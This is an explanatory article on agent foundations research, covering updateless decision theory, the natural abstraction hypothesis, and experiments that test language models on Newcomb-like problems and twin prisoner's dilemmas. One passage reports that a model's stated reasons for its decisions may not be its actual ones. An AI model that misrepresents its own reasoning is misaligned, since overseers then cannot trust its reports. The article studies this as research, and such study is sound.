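# Can theories of abstraction be tested on trained neural networks?

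## Background: updatelessness, abstraction and trained networks

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals and world models are. It is meant to help with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people want them to. Early work in the field was largely about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Some researchers have since turned to abstraction, studying how a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail can still support good predictions. One reason they give is that they can test claims about abstraction on trained neural networks.

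### Agent foundations

The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the institute's technical agenda under six topics:

- how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself
- what makes a decision a good one
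- how to reason without the time to work out every logical consequence of what one knows
- how to trust a successor more intelligent than oneself
- how to design a system that does not resist correction
- how a system could learn what people value

MIRI gave the paper its present title in July 2016, in a note added to its 2014 announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The new title was meant to distinguish the work from a second agenda that MIRI was about to pursue in parallel.

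Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice because a smarter-than-human system might find strategies its designers never imagined, so even extensive testing would leave them unsure how it would behave outside the test. The designers would also need a formal understanding of what problem the system solves and why it can solve it. Understanding why has to wait until such systems exist, but work on formally describing the problem could start at once. Their model was computer chess, for which Claude Shannon described in 1950 an idealized player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No machine can build that tree, but it is hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without the idea of a full search.

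Trouble starts in cases that look trivial. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to work out that it will take the $10. To compare the options it still needs to know what would happen if it took the $5, and the usual formula for conditional probability breaks down:

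P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0

People manage this choice without effort. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that theorists do not yet understand.

### Updatelessness

A second family of puzzles concerns observations. Updatelessness means choosing the policy that looks best before any observation, and keeping to it after observing. A policy here specifies a response to each thing the agent might see.

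The standard illustration is the thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and predicts people's choices without error, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. The player first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

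| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on what it sees looks only at the tails column, where refusing is better by $100. An updateless agent looks at the last column and pays. If the player had known of the game beforehand, a contract with a penalty for refusing would have made paying sensible for either kind of agent. Nesov rules this out by having the player learn of the game too late. The puzzle does not require a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better for any q above 0.505.

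A player who pays gives up $100 for a benefit in a world that did not come about, and Nesov ends by asking whether that counts as winning. Playing the game would not settle whether one should pay, since people on both sides agree on every payoff in the table.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game with no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a Low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a High card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob stays at p = ½ and she loses 25 cents every game, so she does better by hiding Low cards as well as High ones.

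Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, turns this into a general rule that an agent should act as its earlier self would have committed it to act. Following the rule takes a lot of computation. With two actions and ten possible observations, an agent that waits for its observation compares two options, while an agent that plans ahead compares 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. The rule also requires an earlier self who can foresee every possible situation, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any agent smaller than its world could do so.

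### Abstraction and the ideal gas

Such an agent cannot hold a complete model of the world either, so it has to use high-level models that describe tables and chairs and leave out the atoms. Demski and Garrabrant listed these models among their open problems because standard probability theory gives no good account of how descriptions at different levels relate to each other.

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most detail and keeps what is needed for some class of predictions. One can write it as a function f that maps the full state x to a much smaller f(x). *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) uses the example of a computer chip. A description of every electron is impractical to work with, but the voltages at certain points predict the chip's behavior almost as well. The ideal logic circuit is a higher-level abstraction that drops the exact voltages too.

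The ideal gas is a cleaner example. A liter of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure holds about 2.4 × 10²² atoms, and a full description takes six numbers for each atom, three for position and three for velocity. Soon, though, only the total energy, the number of atoms and the volume of the container are still useful for prediction.

Chaos erases this information. If billiard balls of radius R are a distance L apart, a small error in the direction of one ball grows by a factor of roughly L/(2R) when it strikes the next. For balls 6 cm across and 60 cm apart, the factor is ten, so an error of a billionth of a radian becomes an error of about one radian after nine collisions. By then an observer cannot predict the ball's direction. Helium atoms are much further apart relative to their size, and each one collides billions of times a second.

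The laws of motion are reversible, so the information survives, but nobody can use it. With a growth factor of ten, every collision makes one more decimal digit of the starting angle matter, and any real measurement has a limited number of digits. Energy is an exception because collisions pass it from atom to atom without changing the total. The number of atoms and the size of the box also stay the same.

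The alignment researcher John Wentworth concludes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that, after a short time, the best available forecast given those three quantities is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the textbook spread of molecular speeds. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be left with the same three quantities, because the reason lies in the gas and has little to do with how the observer's mind works. These quantities are also enough to make useful predictions. For a gas of single atoms, pressure times volume equals two thirds of the total kinetic energy. If the atoms in a liter carry 150 joules between them, the pressure is about 100,000 pascals, roughly that of the atmosphere, whatever any one atom is doing.

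*The Classical Ideal Gas* (Swendsen, 2019) gives the strict definition of an ideal gas, in which the particles do not interact, but the argument from chaos needs collisions. The example works better with a gas of tiny hard spheres, spread so thinly that the ideal gas law very nearly holds. The three numbers are also enough only once the gas has settled. While currents still move through the box, tracking them improves the forecast.

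The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes from cases like this one. Under this hypothesis, a summary containing a small part of the information about a system is enough to predict its effects far away or much later, and many different minds, human and artificial, learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth developed the hypothesis, and Chan, Lang and Jenner explain why one might expect its second half to follow from its first. Most fine detail is lost before it can affect anything else, so minds with quite different aims still have to predict from the same few quantities. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the motion of each hair. The gas is about as favorable a case as there is, because conservation laws determine its summary exactly, and there is no such law for "tree" or "chair".

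### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

To make "information about a system" exact, researchers borrow three quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is a written record of it, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For tosses of two separate fair coins, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

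Two variables are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if someone who already knows Z learns nothing about either from seeing the other. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z). Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. The chance of two heads is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, above the 0.25 that independent tosses would give, and the tosses share 0.32 bits of mutual information. If they know that they drew the 90% coin, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as independence requires, and the first toss no longer helps them predict the second.

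The identity of the coin is a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed. Temperature plays a similar role in the gas. The speeds of atoms on the left of the box are informative about speeds on the right because both reflect the temperature. An observer who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the speeds on one side by measuring those on the other.

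### Trained networks

The gas is an example of what Wentworth calls the territory-first way of studying abstraction, which starts from physical systems. In the mind-first way, which starts from learners, researchers train a neural network on data from the physical world, work out how it represents that world internally, repeat this with other network designs and other data, and look for what recurs.

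A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula is computed in layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. For example, if the input is (1, 2), the two sets of weights are (3, −1) and (−2, 0.5), and the constants are zero, then the sums are 3 − 2 = 1 and −2 + 1 = −1, and the layer outputs (1, 0). The next layer takes that list as its input. Each position in the list is called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain.

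Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. People choose the data, the measure of error and the arrangement of layers, but not what the numbers computed in the middle layers will represent. It is therefore informative if separately trained networks end up with similar representations.

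A layer's activations are the numbers the network computes there for one input. In the example, the input (1, 2) produces the activations (1, 0). A representation is the map from every possible input to its activations at a chosen layer. In a large language model, a single layer produces thousands of activations for each word or word fragment.

Because a network is software, anyone who has its weights can read all of this. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) contrasts this with neuroscience, where researchers can record from only some neurons, with noise, in an animal that will eventually die. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and then return to the same neurons, unchanged. They can also inspect every connection and its strength. Different laboratories can study the same network, so one group can directly check another's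 finding about a particular neuron.

Reading a neuron's activations is not enough to separate cause from correlation. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs may be detecting dogs, ears, or fur. Researchers can help separate the two by overwriting an activation in the middle of a computation, letting the remaining layers run, and seeing what changes in the output. Olah gives two early examples. Bau and colleagues switched off neurons in an image generator, which removed trees and windows from its pictures. Hilton and colleagues removed features from a game-playing network, which left it unable to detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills intact.

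This access is not enough to understand a network, because the numbers are unlabeled. It also requires the weights, which companies keep private for many leading models, so much outside research relies on models whose developers have released them.

In the usual experiment, the weights stay fixed and the same input always gives the same activations, so randomness comes from the choice of input. When the experimenter picks an image or a sentence at random from a collection, each activation becomes a random variable that has an entropy and shares mutual information with neighboring activations. The entropy and mutual information therefore depend on the collection as well as on the network.

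## The argument that abstraction can be tested on networks and updatelessness cannot

Researchers can measure mutual information inside a network, but the number is useful to agent foundations only if some theory implies what it should be. According to one argument, theories of abstraction have such implications and theories of updatelessness do not. It has four premises:

1. Which abstractions a learner forms is a fact about that learner.
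2. Trained networks are learners that researchers can open and inspect.
3. How an ideal agent should decide is a norm, and no observed behavior can refute a norm.
4. Theory grows faster where evidence can refute it.

If all four are true, someone who wants a better theory of agents should expect faster progress from studying abstraction than from studying updatelessness.

Suppose researchers trained a thousand networks to forecast a gas in a box, and all of them forecast well, but nobody could recover the total energy from any network's activations. That would be strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. If a thousand people played Nesov's counterfactual mugging and all refused to pay, a defender of updatelessness could still say that they all made the same mistake, and the result would not contradict this.

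The argument compares a factual question about abstraction with a normative question about decisions. But abstraction also raises normative questions, such as which summary an agent with limited memory should keep, and decisions also raise factual ones, such as how a trained network behaves when another program can predict it. If researchers can test the factual questions about decisions too, the advantage belongs to factual questions in general, not to abstraction in particular.

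### Wentworth's reasons for studying abstraction

The four premises are a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the contrast with updatelessness in this form. Wentworth's main reason for studying abstraction is different. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he calls abstraction a robust bottleneck, a subproblem that blocks many routes to aligned AI. For example, an engineer who wants to steer a network by editing its concepts has to know which structures inside it are the concepts, and researchers now guess that they are neurons, or directions in activation space. A theorist who wants to define a thing that copies itself, such as a bacterium, has to define when one thing counts as a copy of another.

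Wentworth treats easier testing as a benefit of a finished theory. He hopes for a "grand theorem" that links the structures training produces inside a learner to the natural abstractions in its environment. A theorist could then check a proposed definition of "a thing that copies itself" by looking for the matching structure in trained networks. Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it looks, because researchers can already read every number in a network, but without such a theorem they do not know which numbers to compare with the theory.

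Wentworth also looks for feedback outside networks. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he proposes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. One commenter objected that he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, when he should have studied particular concepts in detail first.

Wentworth comes closest to the contrast in an earlier post, *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. It considers two copies of one program whose choices jointly determine the outcome. Under functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth tries to reach a similar conclusion solely from how the programs can be described. Calling a program an agent is an abstraction that keeps what the program maximizes and drops how it calculates. In his account, an abstraction is valid if the details it drops from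 one part of a system are independent of those it drops from another part, given the summaries it keeps. The two copies calculate in the same way, so the dropped details match, and describing one copy as a separate agent is invalid. Describing both as one agent avoids the problem.

A theorist who takes this approach asks "Is it valid to describe this system as an agent?" instead of "Is this decision optimal?" The question is still partly normative, because the theorist must first fix a notion of optimality to say what an agent is. Wentworth also pointed out a large gap, which he called "kind of embarrassing". The outcome depends only on what the copies do, so it is unclear why similarities in how they calculate should matter. He discussed neither updatelessness nor trained networks in the post.

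### The 2021 project and the abstraction thermometer

In April 2021, Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund for at least six months. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he described the hypothesis as ultimately an empirical claim but said nobody yet had the tools to test it. He split the hypothesis into three sub-claims, each with its own kind of experiment.

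| Sub-claim | Content | Planned experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that is relevant far away | Simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts fits in a short summary |
| Human-compatibility | People use these summaries in everyday thought and language | Check whether people recognize the summaries that come out of the simulation |
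| Convergence | Many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries | Train learners in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them |

Only the convergence experiment needs trained networks, and convergence is the part of the hypothesis that networks can test most directly. However, Wentworth considered convergence more mathematical than abstractability and human-compatibility, which he regarded as the empirical sub-claims. He thought it should be settled with theorems if possible, though experiments would probably have to show which theorems to look for.

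Wentworth first needed a faster algorithm for finding what information travels from one part of a simulation to another. The obvious method is to average over every possible state of the variables in between, but just 100 yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states. Once he had a faster method, he planned to train various learners in various environments and see which abstractions they picked up. He would then build a model that fitted the results, design new tests for it, and repeat. Experiments would probe the cases that theorems did not cover.

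Wentworth's goal was an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that takes in an environment and outputs its abstractions in a standard format. For the final test, researchers would point it at the real world and check whether the output contained things people recognize. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he describes a similar instrument, the pragmascope. Its user would train a network on an environment, find the structures that the grand theorem picks out, and translate them into a form people can read.

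Such an instrument needs calibration. If it produced a list of things nobody recognized, the hypothesis might be false or the instrument faulty. Makers can check an ordinary thermometer in melting ice and boiling water. The nearest equivalent in the 2021 plan is the simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows. Success there would still leave some doubt about the real world, where nobody knows the correct abstractions in advance.

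### Selection theorems

Later that year, Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a general program for finding the kind of theorem that the convergence claim needs. A selection theorem describes the structure that a selection process, such as training or evolution, tends to produce across a broad class of environments. The best-known examples are the coherence theorems, which state roughly that an agent whose choices nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity.

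Experiments can show that a theorem's assumptions fail for real networks, though they can't refute its proof. Suppose researchers find a small mechanism in one network and use a selection theorem to trace it to a feature of the training data. A network with a different design, trained on similar data, should then contain a corresponding mechanism. If careful searches find none, either the theorem does not apply to real training or the researchers misinterpreted the first network.

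One reviewer welcomed the program for this reason, having worried that agent foundations might drift away from the AI systems people build. The same reviewer warned that the assumptions behind the coherence theorems had already caused problems. The theorems require preferences that never change, that rank every pair of options and that do not depend on how the agent reached its current state. People do not have such preferences, and neither do financial markets, although markets are hard to exploit.

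Selection theorems can also be about decisions. Linda Linsefors, commenting on Wentworth's post, described a paper she wrote with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell on learning algorithms for repeated choices with unknown payoffs. They proved results about how these algorithms behave when the payoff depends on both the action taken and how likely the learner was to take each action, as it would if someone were predicting the learner. Wentworth agreed that this was "definitely a selection theorem". So there are facts about which decisions a learner comes to make, just as there are about which abstractions it forms.

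### Newcomb-like problems put to language models

Several groups have tested language models' decisions directly. Most of these tests are based on Newcomb's problem, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes along with its main variants. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

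Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its act. The boxes' contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its act is evidence of. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000q dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q) dollars. Taking one box is better for any q above 0.5005.

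The largest set of such questions is DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 407 of them have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theory. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and don't count toward a model's score because they have no objectively correct answers. The benchmark therefore separates facts from norms in the same way as premise 3.

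More capable models do tend to view evidential decision theory more favorably. Anthropic found this trend in an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), and Oesterheld and colleagues had found it earlier. In an informal survey, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, all the models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers are much more divided, and in a 2020 survey of the profession the most popular answer was to take both boxes, at about 39%.

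According to the survey, the models might agree because they picked up the answer from people who write about decision theory online, because the argument for one box is easier to make in words, or because they have "converged on something True". A similar survey, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, adds that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In a pilot test, models were less inclined to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

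That other problem is the twin prisoner's dilemma. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the researchers used these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | +1 each | −1 for the model, +2 for the copy |
| Model defects | +2 for the model, −1 for the copy | 0 each |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, because it gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

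Similarity can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, defecting is worth 2(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 0.75. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in models' written reasoning, the first more often.

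Nine models played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten runs per step. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and made the full switch between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity, but in none at 90% or 100%.

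Some of this behavior had little to do with real similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when the experimenters said that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise.

The Kimi experiment tested whether training could change the attitudes of Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. For each version of the dilemma, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages (7 − 8)/15 ≈ −0.07 points and each defector 16/15 ≈ 1.07. Defectors score higher than cooperators in every mixed group, so this training pushes a model toward defection, even though each answer would earn one point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

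After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side, and two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the original model answered yes in 0 of 20 tries, and the trained model in 18 of 20. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 tries.

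None of this shows how an agent should decide. The capability trend is the best candidate for such evidence, since one might give weight to strong reasoners' opinions as one does to experts'. But the models learned from overlapping human writing, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Kimi's opinion also changed under rewards that contained no new argument for causal decision theory.

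Most of these tests do not distinguish updatelessness from its rivals. Taking one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is compatible with both updating and updateless approaches, but the transparent version distinguishes them. In that version, the player can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put a million in one of them only if it expected the player to take that box alone on seeing the money. A player who sees the million and updates on it takes both boxes, whether it follows evidential or causal decision theory. An updateless player takes only the box with the million, because only players with that policy find the million there.

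Premise 3 therefore still holds as a claim about norms, but the experiments undermine the inference from it that evidence cannot bear on any part of decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues asked in 2024 whether training in Newcomb-like environments would incline a model toward causal decision theory in general. The scoring rule gave a reason to expect defection during training, but nobody knew whether the effect would spread to abstract questions until it was tested.

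### The dispute over experiments in agent foundations

Some researchers doubt that premise 4 applies to their subject. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field is not really mathematics or science. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, but agent foundations must eventually describe real agents. Scientists usually start from something they can observe, but the powerful agents Altair wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair also does not think present models display the phenomenon, and compares being asked about experiments to being asked why one has not soldered a prototype.

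On this view, researchers lack understanding rather than data. They already know the mathematics of computation and the algorithms by which AI systems learn, but they still need to work out what follows from them. Altair's example is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had found the right definition of computation, theorists could make progress without checking each step against a machine.

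In reply to the post, one commenter argued that people and existing AI models are both agents to some degree, and that experiments on the models are easy to run. If a theory describes neither, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems. The commenter also called the famous cases of elegant mathematics that later proved useful a biased sample, because elegant mathematics that never proved useful tends to be forgotten. Computation, the commenter added, may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that happens to have a clean definition.

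Another commenter defended armchair work with examples including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that scientists later tested such ideas in experiments, fixing some and discarding others.

Altair's reply narrowed the post's claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like training a network, not every kind of contact with reality. Altair constantly worried about whether the assumptions were realistic enough and planned to apply the theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years there was no such theory yet, and Altair would not have been surprised if it took a few more years.

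A second critic compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter experiments can't reach, and asked for predictions about current systems. A researcher in the field replied that they had predicted language models would be reasonably good at forecasting sequences produced by randomly chosen computer programs, without further training, and apparently the models are. The researcher called the link to the theory "very loose".

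The example of Turing was also less helpful than Altair had thought. A commenter pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that the practical work on computers came afterwards. So Turing began with a precise problem, while Altair says agent foundations researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects to study.

Altair has a fair point about work at that stage, since a theory without definitions makes no predictions to refute. But theorists of abstraction can no longer use this defense, because they have exact definitions and theorems, and they chose a subject on which trained networks can supply evidence.

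### Four criteria for empirical contact

A reader who reviewed Wentworth's 2021 plan asked what would count as success and what would count as failure. Any verdict on the argument needs an answer to that. Here, a theory has empirical contact with trained networks if it meets four criteria together:

1. Researchers can measure some quantity on a network. They compute it from weights, activations or outputs by a fixed procedure, so that two groups with the same network and the same inputs get the same number.
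2. They use the theory to predict that quantity before they measure it.
3. The result could have gone against the prediction. If an untrained network would give the same number, or if every rival theory implies it, the measurement is no test.
4. The theory changes in response. After a failure, its supporters drop or narrow a claim. A success can change a theory too, for instance by showing which of two definitions to keep.

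The Kimi experiment does well on the first three. Anyone can recompute the share of answers that favor causal decision theory, and the researchers had a reason to expect that share to rise, though it might not have. But they were testing a claim about training, and the result has not changed any theory of how agents should decide.

Wentworth gives an example of the fourth criterion in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. Some theorists hope to find agents by looking for physical systems that contain a model of their surroundings. He tried a simplified version of this by searching for a simple kind of probabilistic model in equations that biologists had fitted to how *E. coli* steer by chemical signals. The answers were numerically unstable because the definition was too loose about what counted as a match. Wentworth concluded that the definition lacked constraints that people rely on when they see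 something as an agent. One candidate is that the variables in an agent's model must correspond to things in its environment, and explaining that correspondence is a problem about abstraction. This example involves a bacterium, but meeting the criteria would take the same kind of correction from a trained network.

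## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts about networks

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence from a network may bear on one of them but not the others. Wentworth's 2021 plan listed three claims, and Chan, Lang and Jenner divided the hypothesis more finely in 2023. They start from a background claim that the world abstracts well. Four further claims, which they call the universality hypothesis, concern what different learners have in common. The rest concern the mathematics, and the main one is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which is information that one can recover from many different parts of a system.

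Chan, Lang and Jenner did not attach a test to each claim, but the wording implies what researchers should find in trained networks.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The world abstracts well | A forecasting network can squeeze its input into a few numbers and still predict distant or later events nearly as well | Accuracy keeps rising steadily with every number added |
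| Most learners draw on one small set of abstractions | Networks with different designs and tasks keep the same quantities and drop the same details | Equally accurate networks keep largely different quantities |
| The set is roughly discrete | Across many networks, the quantities fall into tight groups with gaps between them | The quantities spread evenly, with no gaps |
| General learners can acquire all of it | A broadly trained network picks up an unfamiliar concept from a few examples | Some concept that other learners use stays out of its reach, however many examples it sees |
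| Humans and networks both use it | Researchers can find familiar concepts in a network, and editing them changes its output as expected | Accurate networks rely on quantities that people cannot grasp even after long study |
| Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | The quantities a network keeps can be worked out from many separate parts of its input | The network relies on general concepts that only one part of the input reveals |

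### How firm the predictions are

John Maxwell, commenting on the 2021 plan, suggested testing the first row by measuring how much each additional number improves prediction. Maxwell expected the returns to diminish but not to reach zero, since minor details such as currents in a box of gas can still improve a forecast slightly. A sharp bend in the curve would therefore support the claim, but the hypothesis does not specify how sharp it must be. The result also depends on distance, since a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy.

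Wentworth had cited his Telephone Theorem as a reason to expect small summaries. The theorem concerns a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before, like a message whispered from person to person. Information about the first stage can never increase along the way, so the amount that survives must level off. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out in an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, that the theorem doesn't limit how much survives. It also holds for a file that a thousand computers copy perfectly, one after another. Wentworth later agreed that he had claimed too much, so the size of the summary still has to be measured.

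A theorem supports part of the claim that learners share a small set of abstractions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on whether an event will follow a series of actions. Suppose the event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another, and an agent's memory is in the same state after both. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so on average it wins half its bets. An agent that could tell the histories apart would win 80%. An agent that bets nearly as well as possible must therefore have different memory states after such histories. Nayebi proves that if two agents bet this well on the same family of bets, and neither keeps any distinction that the clear-cut bets don't require, then each agent's memory can be computed from the other's.

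As with other selection theorems, experiments can test only the assumptions of Nayebi's theorem. Real networks may keep distinctions that no bet requires, and these could vary between networks. The agreement in the theorem also comes from shared tasks. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies considerable overlap even between learners with different tasks, because it holds that most tasks depend on the same few quantities. Comparing networks trained for different purposes is therefore a more informative test of the hypothesis.

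A general learner can lack some natural abstractions and still pick them up quickly. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but forms one soon after seeing it. Wentworth argues that capable learners will share this ability, starting from cases where goals become clear only later. For example, a player who learns a game's winning conditions halfway through benefits from having already gathered resources and information and understood whatever is likely to matter. If Wentworth is right, a network trained on a broad range of tasks should learn unfamiliar concepts more easily than one trained on a single narrow task.

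A mismatch between networks and people is easy to explain away. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on a standard collection of photographs rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people learn from moving scenes rather than still photographs, that the design of these networks favors repeating patterns, or that the classifiers were not yet capable enough. Chris Olah has conjectured that very simple models have clear concepts, stronger ones have confused concepts, models near human level have clear ones again, and models well beyond it may have alien ones. Almost any single network would fit somewhere in this sequence. To make the prediction testable, researchers would have to say beforehand which data and what level of ability should be enough for a network's concepts to match people's.

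For redundant information, the appendix contains a fairly detailed proposal based on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A researcher would train a network to generate realistic digits, then take one image and redraw it one pixel at a time, choosing each new value using the network's estimate of which values are likely given all the other pixels. After many rounds, only information shared by several pixels would survive. The hopeful prediction is that a six would remain a six in roughly the same handwriting.

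A second network would extract the same information by compressing each image as far as possible while ensuring that, given the compressed version, no pixel helps to predict another. If the compressed version contained the digit and the style, and matched what survived the redrawing, that would support the mathematics as well as the claims about discreteness and about humans and networks.

Chan, Lang and Jenner offered this as a starting point and listed serious problems with it. The generating network would assign high probability to some images that look nothing like digits, and the calculation might be intractable. If the compressed version looked meaningless, the researcher could not easily tell whether it lacked a familiar concept or encoded one in an unfamiliar way. The experiment would also examine the network's learned distribution of images rather than its activations, so it would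 not show whether the network uses the digit's identity internally.

### Useful and unique abstractions

Maxwell thought the strong form of the hypothesis was probably false. People have nearly identical brains, yet languages, cultures and academic fields categorize the world differently, and some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Maxwell proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". If only the useful version holds, several compact summaries of a thing may all support good predictions, and a network may learn one that people do not use. In the unique version, each phenomenon has one natural summary, which any network that predicts the phenomenon well has probably found. The useful version was enough to keep Maxwell optimistic, because a system that learned many abstractions would probably have the human ones among them.

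Kaj Sotala, another commenter, gave an example from navigation, where Polynesian and Western sailors successfully cross the same sea but picture the voyage differently. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island, off to the side, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes does not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors use.

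Wentworth answers objections of this kind by arguing that the available abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind's data and values affect which abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available. A mind may have or lack the concept of a tree, but no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different. His evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples. If possible meanings formed a continuum, a few examples could not single one out.

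One commenter doubted this and compared concepts to a compressed picture of a dog. If the measure of error changes slightly, the best compression should change slightly too, so concepts should vary smoothly with a learner's values and training. Wentworth replied with an analogy to points scattered in six clumps. Different algorithms will draw the edges of the clumps a little differently, and some will merge the six into two or three, but there is no continuous range of groupings in between. So he allows small differences between learners. He also gives up the strictest kind of uniqueness, because two learners may pick different options from the same discrete set.

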